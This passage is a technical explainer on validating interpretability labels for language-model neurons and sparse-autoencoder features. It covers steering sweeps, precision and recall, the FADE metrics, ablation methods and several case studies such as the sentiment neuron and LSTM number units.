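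To test the label, the researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected twelve answers to each at five steering strengths. They added the feature's direction, scaled to the chosen strength, at every token of the prompt and the answer. A program then searched the answers for phrases such as "as an AI" and "language model". A second program flagged very short answers and immediate repetition as broken text.

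| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Suppressing the feature made disclaimers rarer, as it should if the feature produces them. But amplifying it also made them rarer, lowering the rate from 87.5 per cent to 34.4 per cent and then to zero. If the feature produces disclaimers, amplifying it should have raised the rate or, since the rate was already high, left it about the same.

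At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice. Asked whether it was sentient, it once answered that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Such words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. The same pattern appeared on eight other introspective questions, where the disclaimer rate was 23 per cent without steering, 8 per cent at −500 and 2 per cent at +500.

### What the steering sweep rules out

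The sweep rules out the simplest causal reading of the label, that more of this feature means more disclaimers. The feature could still be related to disclaimers at its ordinary strength, because the steering was very strong compared with the model's own activations. The residual stream had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts and 840 on the answers, so at a strength of 1,000 the added vector was longer than the average residual stream while the model was writing its answer. Weaker steering may have a different effect, so the sweep would be more informative if it included several strengths close to zero.

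Much of the text at +500 was also damaged, which the second program missed. The researchers checked for repeated five-word sequences and limited vocabulary, and found only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Many of the damaged answers repeated phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. A model that keeps repeating itself has less opportunity to write a disclaimer, so part of the fall in disclaimers may be a side effect of the repetition.

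Damage is unlikely to explain everything, because it would not by itself make contemplative words 25 times as common. A better explanation may be that the label is too narrow. Qwen's answers to introspective questions combine disclaimers with talk about the inner life. The feature might track talk about the inner life, which usually takes the form of a disclaimer in Qwen's answers. Two labellers who saw the steered answers without knowing their origin described a contemplative framing that the model applied to any topic. But the evidence for the label "introspective talk" comes only from steered outputs. The label still needs to be tested on inputs, such as text in which a person reflects on their feelings without disclaiming anything.

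The researchers consider a Gemma-2-2B feature with a similar label, "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison", a cleaner example of the same problem. Suppressing the feature at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent, while 88.9 per cent of answers remained intact. The label predicts fewer disclaimers when the feature is suppressed, so the fall supports the label, although the rise in "we" shows that it is incomplete. The Gemma result therefore doesn't reproduce the most surprising part of the Qwen result.

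Suppressing the Qwen feature together with two others, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder, sometimes replaced the content of answers with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers to a mixed set of questions, including 4 of 12 recipes for tomato soup. Suppressing any one of the three at a strength of −500 left the soup recipe intact. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push, produced no such codes in 360 answers. A feature that only produced disclaimers should have no part in writing recipes, so this also suggests that the label is too narrow. But the effect was rare, and it concerns the three features as a group.

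These results don't show how often labels fail in this way. The researchers steered each of the 50 features most associated with Qwen's introspective answers at a range of strengths. They used a rule, fixed in advance, to detect a change from one coherent style to another. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the answers. It did not flag the disclaimer feature, partly because it measured a feature's effect using words from that feature's top examples, and those words became more common under steering. At the strengths that changed Qwen's style, much of its text was already repetitive, so the low count may be due more to the model than to the labels.

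### A coffee feature that fires on "coffin"

Labels for ordinary objects can fail too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's work on SAE features with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found and steered features, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

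The example in their title is a feature for coffee that also activates on coffins. The two words are unrelated in meaning but share their first four letters, so the feature may partly track spelling. A list of top examples about coffee could easily hide this, because "coffin" is rare in text about drinks and might activate the feature only weakly. Testing the feature on "espresso" and "coffer" would show how much meaning and spelling each contribute, since "espresso" is related to coffee only in meaning and "coffer" only in spelling.

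## Testing what a neuron responds to

Testing the coffee feature on "espresso" and "coffer" is one case of a procedure that works for any label describing what a neuron responds to. A researcher can:

1. list the quantities that the neuron might track, including the one in the label;
2. sample text from the whole range of the neuron's activations;
3. write inputs on which the listed quantities disagree;
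4. score every quantity on text that played no part in writing the label.

### Listing the rivals

Suppose a neuron's top twenty examples are all sentences from weather reports, such as "Expect a high of 31 degrees", and its activation always peaks at "degrees". The obvious label is "temperature".

Each kind of proxy suggests an alternative to the label. The neuron might track the word "degrees", which is a surface cue; weather, which often co-occurs with temperatures in this text collection; or how high the temperature is, which is computed from the labelled quantity. Broader and narrower versions of the label, such as "measurements" and "temperatures in forecasts", are also worth listing.

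### Why top examples say nothing about recall

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of fitting inputs that make the neuron fire. Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences, of which 500 mention a temperature. The table shows three neurons that could all have produced the same top twenty examples.

| What the neuron tracks | Fires on temperature sentences | Fires on other sentences | Precision in top 20 | Overall precision | Recall |
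|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 500 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The word "degrees" | 200 | 50 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Temperatures in forecasts | 25 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Recall depends on the temperature sentences on which the neuron does not fire, so it cannot be measured from the neuron's top examples, or even from every sentence on which it fires. The third neuron fires only on temperatures, but it misses 95 per cent of them.

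### Sampling the whole range of activations

To estimate recall, the researcher also has to read sentences on which the neuron does not fire. A random sample would contain few firings, so sampling each range of activation separately is more efficient. The researcher must then weight the results by how common each range is.

Take the neuron that tracks "degrees", which fires on 250 sentences and is silent on 9,750. The researcher reads 50 sentences of the first kind and finds 40 temperatures, then reads 200 of the second kind and finds 6. Without weighting, recall appears to be 40/46, or 87 per cent. With weighting:

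temperature sentences with firing ≈ 40/50 × 250 = 200

temperature sentences without firing ≈ 6/200 × 9,750 ≈ 293

recall ≈ 200 / (200 + 293) ≈ 41%

The correct figure is 40 per cent. For a real neuron, the researcher should also examine weak and strong firings separately, because different things may cause them.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

Natural text may contain few sentences that fit one explanation of a neuron but not its rival, so the researcher writes some, as with the matched passages for the sentence counter. Comparing two explanations takes four kinds of sentence, which fit both explanations, only the first, only the second, or neither. The activations here are invented averages over many sentences of each kind, measured at the last word.

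| | Uses "degrees" | Doesn't use "degrees" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "The oven is at 200 degrees": 4.0 | "The oven is at 200 Celsius": 0.2 |
| No temperature | "She turned the wheel 90 degrees": 3.8 | "She turned the wheel 90 times": 0.1 |

Adding the word raises the activation by 3.8 when there is a temperature and by 3.7 when there isn't. Adding a temperature raises it by only 0.2 with the word and 0.1 without it, so this neuron tracks the word. If the activation had been high only when both the word and a temperature were present, neither label alone would have been right.

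Ma and colleagues inserted cue words into ordinary text to test supposed reasoning features. The method covers only part of this table. It shows whether a cue word is enough to activate the neuron, but not whether the neuron responds to the labelled property when the word is missing.

The final step is to score the rivals on new text, for example by their F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

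For the "degrees" neuron, the label "temperature" scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53, while "the word 'degrees'" scores 1. Comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at either alone, because few labels for real neurons score close to 1.

### Checking the metrics themselves

A metric is useful here only if it gives a wrong label a lower score than the right one, and many common metrics fail to do so. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 metrics by corrupting the concept labels (the record of which inputs contain the concept), which should lower a good metric's score. Its *missing labels test* deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Its *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

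The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each metric fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several image and language models. Precision and recall mean the same as above, though the paper swaps the two names.

| Metric | Labels deleted | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
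| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |

Only the last five passed, which required more than 90 per cent on both tests, for the real neurons and for simulated ones. (Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both the concept and a firing, divided by the number with either.)

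Precision does not detect extra labels because it excludes inputs on which the neuron does not fire. In the paper's example, a neuron fires on the two dogs and one cat in a set of six animal pictures. "Pet" and "animal" both have a precision of 1, but the intersection over union is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

Most of the other failures occur because the neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.2 per cent of inputs and the labels match its firing exactly. Doubling the number of positive labels makes only 0.2 per cent of all labels wrong, so accuracy falls from 100 to 99.8 per cent, while correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

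The way researchers choose inputs can make even a good metric unreliable. The simulation scores for GPT-2 neurons were correlations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* imitated this with 25 inputs of each kind. In the example, a random input has a 0.2 per cent chance of carrying an extra label, so the 25 random inputs include one only about 5 per cent of the time, and the correlation usually stays the same. The paper gives this as the reason labels with very high simulation scores did so much worse in Huang and colleagues' audit.

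The paper also tested the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation reached 0.88 on a measure of how reliably the correct labels outscored the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. With the mixed sample, it reached only 0.66.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient, because they corrupt labels at random, while a proxy differs from the labelled property systematically. Correlation passes both checks, yet the label "sentence ending" still correlates strongly with the invented sentence counter. The problem there is the lack of a better label for comparison, not the metric.

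### Separating the ways a label can fail

One score also can't show *why* a label is poor, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures, three for what activates a feature and one for that feature's effect on the output.

*Clarity* asks whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes sentences that fit the label, and the researchers compare their activations with those of randomly chosen natural sentences:

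clarity = |2 × P(activation on written sentence > activation on random sentence) − 1|

Clarity is 0.8 if the written sentence produces the higher activation in 90 per cent of pairs, and zero if it does so in half of them. Because clarity is an absolute value, a feature whose activation is consistently lower for the labelled concept also scores well.

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural sentences. A language model rates whether each sentence expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard the partial cases. In their experiments, they took 50 sentences from the strongest activations and 450 from across the rest of the range.

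*Purity* uses the same rated sentences to measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision over all possible thresholds:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

pⱼ and rⱼ are the precision and recall at threshold j. If the three sentences that express the concept rank first, second and fifth by activation, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.87.

Purity can reveal that a label is too narrow when the other two scores do not. Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 10,000 sentences and the label covers only 10 of those. The feature still activates more strongly on those 10 than on nearly all the other sentences, so a separation score like responsiveness would be about 0.999. Purity would be only a little over 0.5, because half of the strongest activations do not fit the label.

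The fourth measure, *faithfulness*, is a form of steering. The researchers multiply a neuron's activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues 50 passages. A language model then judges how many continuations express the labelled concept. For SAE features, the researchers instead multiply the feature's highest activation in the text collection.

faithfulness = (highest share − share at zero) / (1 − share at zero)

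Negative results count as zero. If the concept appears in 10 per cent of continuations with the feature at zero and 28 per cent at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.2. However, the highest share across several settings can exceed the share at zero by chance. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether steered text remained meaningful, and that the measure misses neurons that suppress a concept.

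They compared 1,000 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2b with 1,000 SAE features from the same layer. The average scores were:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The SAE features were purer, but their labels were less useful for writing text that would activate them. One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" and had the label "belt". The text that strongly activated it did contain the word, so its purity and responsiveness were high. But a writer who saw only the label would probably write about clothing instead of using the phrase.

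Giving the model that writes the labels more top examples helped only slightly. With 50 examples per neuron instead of 5, average clarity rose from 0.63 to 0.69 and purity from 0.59 to 0.62. All the examples came from the top 1,000 of nearly 89 million sentences, so the extra ones added little variety.

The faithfulness scores support treating a feature's effects as a separate claim from what it responds to. Labels made from the output words that an SAE feature promotes had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels made from top examples. Their clarity was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57.

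### Comparing a word in and out of its role

Most of these measures start with a neuron and test its label. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, starts with a concept and measures how strongly every neuron responds to it. The concepts are parts of the Python programming language, such as the "for" loop, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons.

The method uses three sets of generated code:

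- **Set A** contains the construct in its role, as in "for x in range(n):".
- **Set B** contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment, a string or part of a name.
- **Set C** is ordinary code, generated without any particular construct in mind.

Wilam varies names, nesting, length and nearby statements at the rates found in 253,398 Python files, and logs every choice. Hand-written templates would keep the surroundings fixed, so the result might hold only for those templates, while passages from real code would let the surroundings vary in unknown ways. Each construct has 720 prompts in set A and 720 in set B.

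The activation x comes from the construct's first token. Neurons differ in their usual level and spread, so Wilam standardises each activation:

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

profile entry = mean of z over set A − mean of z over set B

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. There are 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token classes and five fifths of the prompt. If a neuron averages 3 on real loops and 2 on other uses of "for", and σ₀ is 0.5, its entry is (3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2. This means its average on real loops is 2σ₀ higher than on other uses of "for".

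### Noise and null checks

Some of this difference could come from the particular prompts. Wilam therefore generates both sets a second time, keeping eight basic forms of each construct but changing the surroundings. This gives two profiles, each a list of 147,456 numbers, and the distance between them is the unit of noise:

d = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

The median cosine similarity was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. If the profiles of two constructs had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their distance would be 1, or about six noise units.

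Two null checks test whether the method would produce a profile when there is no real difference to find. One shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the prompts, and the other compares two halves of the same set. To pass, the real profile must be larger than 95 per cent of these false ones. It was typically 10.7 times that threshold in the first check and 12.8 times in the second, and at least six times in every case. The checks require the activations for each prompt, which Wilam stored for only 31 of the 188 constructs.

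### Results on OpenCoder-1.5B

For each construct, Wilam took the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries (7,373). Two random sets of this size would share 5 per cent of their neurons. The two draws for the "for" loop shared 87 per cent, which is about the most any comparison could reach.

Python uses "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in one line, so comparing the two tests whether the neurons follow the word or its role. The loop and the comprehension shared only 25 to 27 per cent of their neurons, so the word alone does not determine which neurons respond. The role alone does not determine this either. OpenCoder has different tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line, and loops with these two tokens shared only 49 per cent of their neurons. The labels "the word 'for'" and "a loop" would therefore both be incomplete for the set as a whole.

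A probe could not have shown this. In the trained model, linear probes distinguished set A from set B with a median accuracy of 99.9 per cent, which was too high to rank constructs. Probe accuracy also did not identify the neurons involved.

When Wilam zeroed the selected neurons, the model got worse at predicting tokens that the construct's grammar determines. By the end of pretraining, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random sets of the same size. On average, the loss rose more than with random sets for 14 of the 16 constructs tested. This is evidence that the groups matter, though it does not show what any one neuron does.

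A large entry also does not justify naming a neuron after the construct, because the average neuron belongs to about 8.5 of the selected sets (169 constructs × 0.05). Neurons in the "for" set were especially likely to belong to many others.

The averages could also hide a proxy like the sentence counter. If set A contained full stops at the ends of sentences and set B contained those in "Dr." and "3.5", the counter would have a high average on A and zero on B. Its profile would look just like an ending detector's. A researcher could use Wilam's log to find the error by sorting set A by the number of earlier sentences, but they would first have to suspect that the number mattered.

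### What the profiles leave unmeasured

*Calibrated concept profiles* is a preprint by a single author, Wilam, who studied one model and one programming language and lists replication on a second model as future work. Wilam's own checks also revealed some weaknesses.

For eight compound statements, including "for", "if" and "while", sets A and B differed in which other constructs appeared nearby. Each statement's largest gap in the share of prompts containing a given neighbour was between 19 and 68 percentage points, above the design's limit of 15. Correcting the imbalance for the "for" statement moved its profile by 2.95 noise units. Part of the apparent response to loops may therefore be a response to code that often appears near them, which is the kind of proxy that set B should rule out.

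Changing the mixture of surroundings moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, so a profile describes how a neuron responds to a construct in a particular population of code. The noise unit is too small for some purposes because both draws use the same eight basic forms. Wilam resampled these forms to calculate confidence intervals but did not test a second draw with new forms.

OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data, so Wilam could not measure how much the public Python files differ from it. Wilam also did not compare the generated prompts with real code, test longer contexts, or measure attention or the residual stream.

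### Removing an object from an image

Image models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can remove the labelled object and keep the rest of the scene. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating model to do this for neurons they had automatically labelled in ResNet-50, an image classifier.

Removing the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another reduced the activations of the neurons with those labels nearly to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the activation of a third neuron. These results are evidence against the alternative explanation that the neurons track the setting, such as a mountain landscape or a railway, because the setting remained after the edits.

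The test is less useful for choosing between labels that describe the same object. A neuron that responds to steam trains and a neuron that responds to all trains would both stop activating if the train were removed. Replacing the steam train with an electric one would distinguish them.

The edits can also go wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the image generator sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so it was unclear whether an unexpected activation came from a wrong label or a bad edit. A sensible control is to remove another object of similar size from the same picture. If the activation falls just as much, the edit may be responsible.

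### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some neurons fire more strongly when something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this causally: a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept would lower its activation. A simple network can do this with one positive weight and one negative weight:

n = ReLU(evidence for A − evidence for B)

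The top-activating examples will all contain A and none will contain B, so a person reading them would label the neuron "A". In one of the paper's illustrations, evidence for an Irish setter includes the absence of another breed's snout. That snout cannot appear in a picture of an Irish setter, so examining more of these pictures would not reveal it.

Hesse and colleagues therefore also look at the inputs with the *lowest* activations, measured before the ReLU turns negative values into zero. To test whether these inputs suppress the neurons, they took the 100 images that activated each neuron most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. They tested neurons in the last layer before the classifier in three models. The table gives the average activation.

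| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced the activation by 2.04, compared with 0.30 for random patches. The original object was still in the picture, so the neurons were responding to more than its presence. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, where random patches reduced the activation 40 per cent as much as the least activating ones did.

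The definition is broad, since almost any neuron with negative weights has some input that lowers its activation. It becomes useful when the suppressing inputs have a clear theme and affect what the model does. In a separate experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a model on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch. A standard correction discouraged the model from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But when the patches appeared on malignant lesions instead, the model identified only 17 per cent of them correctly, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43 per cent.

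Hesse and colleagues tested only image models, but the same ambiguity could arise in text. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in passages about money but not in passages about rivers. It might track the financial meaning, or the word "bank" with no mention of a river. The sentence "She walked to the bank" would help distinguish these possibilities because it mentions neither money nor a river.

### Rivals that no one listed

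All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right rival label, and a fixed list may not include it. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a method that starts with the names of 1,000 image categories, then has a language model propose new labels in response to each score. On average, a new label scored higher than any on the original list for 25 per cent of neurons. For one neuron, the best original label was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, but "weightlifting" later scored 1.46. "Weightlifting" still doesn't explain why pool tables activated the neuron.

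The best label's errors sometimes show that the list is incomplete. The text up to a token fully determines a neuron's activation there, so any variation that the label fails to predict must come from something else in the text. A researcher can look for it by sorting examples by the size of the label's error instead of by activation. In the sentence counter, for example, the errors would grow steadily from the first full stop to the last. But if an unlisted quantity always rises and falls with the label in the test material, there will be no errors to find.

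Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron would leave its causal role open, because later layers might ignore its output.

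## Testing what a neuron does

Ablation, interchange interventions and steering can test a label's causal claim only if some results would count against it. It therefore helps to write down in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same.

A feature labelled "French" might help a model to write French, to understand it, or both. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating one such feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French writing, but the model still understood French and kept its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. A researcher who measured only how much French the model wrote would have had no reason to narrow the label to "writing French".

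### Comparing with random neurons of similar size

Most ablations do some damage, so an effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers selected the 1 per cent of units most associated with each grammatical rule in several language models. Replacing their activations with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, so about three quarters of the damage may be unrelated to the rules.

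The gap was much larger in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five heads most important for school mathematics lowered the model's mathematics score by 40.6 per cent, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6 per cent. Zeroing the five mathematics heads lowered performance on general tasks by only 1 per cent.

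Random neurons are a fair comparison only if they resemble the chosen neuron. They should come from the same layer, fire about as often on the test prompts and write vectors of about the same length. It also helps to choose neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another, because a neuron may have ranked first on the original prompts partly by chance.

Luck matters even more when researchers test a whole dictionary of features. If none of 16,384 features had any effect, about 819 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent significance level. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test based on paired ablations that limits the share of false discoveries, even if researchers decide during the test when to stop collecting data.

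### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value affects what the result means. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 1 when it is singular, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "are". The table shows three ways to ablate the neuron on a prompt with a plural subject.

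| Replacement | New activation | Change in logit of "are" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | What does the model lose if the neuron writes nothing? |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 2 | −1 | What does it lose if the neuron no longer distinguishes this prompt from the average one? |
| Value from a singular prompt | 1 | −2 | What happens if the neuron carries another prompt's information? |

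Only 2 of the neuron's 3 units of activation depend on the subject. The other is constant, and zeroing the neuron removes it too, so a zero ablation exaggerates how much the model relies on the neuron to track number. The neurons that Yavuz found for questions about capitals are an extreme case, since almost all of their activation was constant.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

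Mean ablation is gentler, but the mean may also be a value the neuron never takes, such as the 2 in the example. Resampling avoids this by copying an activation from a real input. But if the researcher picks that input at random, half of the replacements in the example will also come from plural prompts and change nothing. A matched prompt that differs only in the subject's number gives a more specific test.

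A fourth option, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), replaces the neuron's activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. It suits cases where the goal is to estimate how well the model could do without the information in the neuron, because this constant causes as little other damage as possible.

The choice between mean and zero ablation sometimes matters very little. Mean ablation of the five mathematics heads lowered the mathematics score by 36.3 per cent, and zero ablation lowered it by 40.6 per cent. In the study of agreement units, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five model families, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations very close to zero, so the two methods were nearly the same intervention. GPT-2's averages were often well away from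 zero. A researcher can check a model's average activations before choosing a method.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model on product reviews and found one unit that corresponded closely to sentiment. Its final activations on film reviews formed two separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the one unit held almost everything the model had retained about sentiment.

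Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
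| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three collections and slightly raised it on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron predicts sentiment well, but the rest of the network holds the same information.

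Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the running language model. Their result refutes the claim that nearly all the sentiment information is in one neuron, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that neuron when it writes. The original paper has some evidence that it does, because fixing the neuron at a positive or negative value made the model write positive or negative reviews. So the neuron may be sufficient to change the tone of a review without being necessary. Ablating it while the model continues a review would test whether it is necessary.

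Donnelly and Roegiest also found that adding "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the Stanford collection reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. The final activations seem to track the sentiment of the most recent words more than that of the whole review.

### Units for singular and plural subjects

Ablation supported a label in another recurrent network. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how a network with 1,300 hidden units chooses between "greets" and "greet" in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". The network has to retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes the plural "cars".

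The researchers zeroed each unit in turn while the network ran, and counted how often it still gave the correct verb the higher probability. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the hardest sentences. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 per cent.

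| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 (plural) | Without unit 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "the boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "the boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "the boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| "the boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
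| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

The dashes matter as much as the losses, because if removing unit 776 had also damaged sentences with singular subjects, the network might simply have needed that unit to predict any verb. In the last two rows, where the verb directly followed its subject, neither unit mattered, so "long-range number" describes the units better than "number".

Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that tracked whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. Zeroing those ten lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than zeroing ten random units did, based on 1,000 random sets. The network therefore has two ways of determining the verb's number, and only one of them still works when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

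Other evidence supports the labels. Each unit's output weights to singular verbs differ clearly from its weights to plural verbs, as expected if the unit selects between the two forms. A third unit, whose activity rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops, has unusually strong connections to the parts of both number units that control when those units store and erase information.

Accuracy near 50 per cent is chance level, which is what we would expect if zeroing the units erased the subject's number. A stronger test would be to copy the states of both units from the singular version of a sentence into the plural version. If the units carry number, the network should then give the wrong verb the higher probability, and accuracy should fall well below 50 per cent.

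### Reading effects from the output weights

A researcher can sometimes predict an intervention's result before running it. Comparing the neuron's output weights with the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses, and this requires no input text.

The clearest example is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which promotes the token " an" (the space is part of the token). Researchers found it while studying how the model chooses between "a" and "an". Their prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model predicted " an" with a probability of 64 per cent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it predicted " a".

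They then ran the lemon prompt with one neuron's activation copied from the apple prompt. Copying neuron 892 alone recovered half of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the whole feedforward layer recovered 49 per cent, so the layer's other neurons made almost no net contribution.

This experiment would have had the same result if the neuron had suppressed " a" instead of promoting " an", because it measured only the difference between the two tokens. The neuron's output weights distinguish these possibilities. They match " an" better than they match any other token, and no other neuron in the model matches " an" as well.

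The neuron's behaviour on ordinary text agrees with its weights. Across about 10 million tokens, the model's top prediction was " an" more often as the activation rose, and at the highest activations it was always " an". Other neurons have output weights that are less specific to a single token. One in layer 28 looked like a neuron for " though", but it also promotes " however", so a label based only on its best-matching token would have been too narrow.

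### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have a large effect on the output even though their weights don't match any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident.

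Their effect comes from the final normalisation, which GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding. It subtracts the residual stream's average and divides the result by its standard deviation, so the vector always ends up about the same length. If one part of the vector grows, the normalisation shrinks the rest.

Suppose the residual stream has length 3 and would give three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 that has no direct effect on any logit. The total length is now √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the original part shrinks to 3/5 of its former size after normalisation:

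logits before: 2, 1, 0 → probabilities 67%, 24%, 9%

logits after: 1.2, 0.6, 0 → probabilities 54%, 30%, 16%

The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small almost ignores about a dozen directions in its 768-dimensional input space. The model's entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. A list of the tokens that such a neuron promotes would therefore be close to meaningless, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron does nothing.

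To measure the hidden effect, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the change in loss. They then repeated the calculation with the scale of the normalisation held at its original value:

share of effect through normalisation = 1 − (change with scale held fixed / change with scale free)

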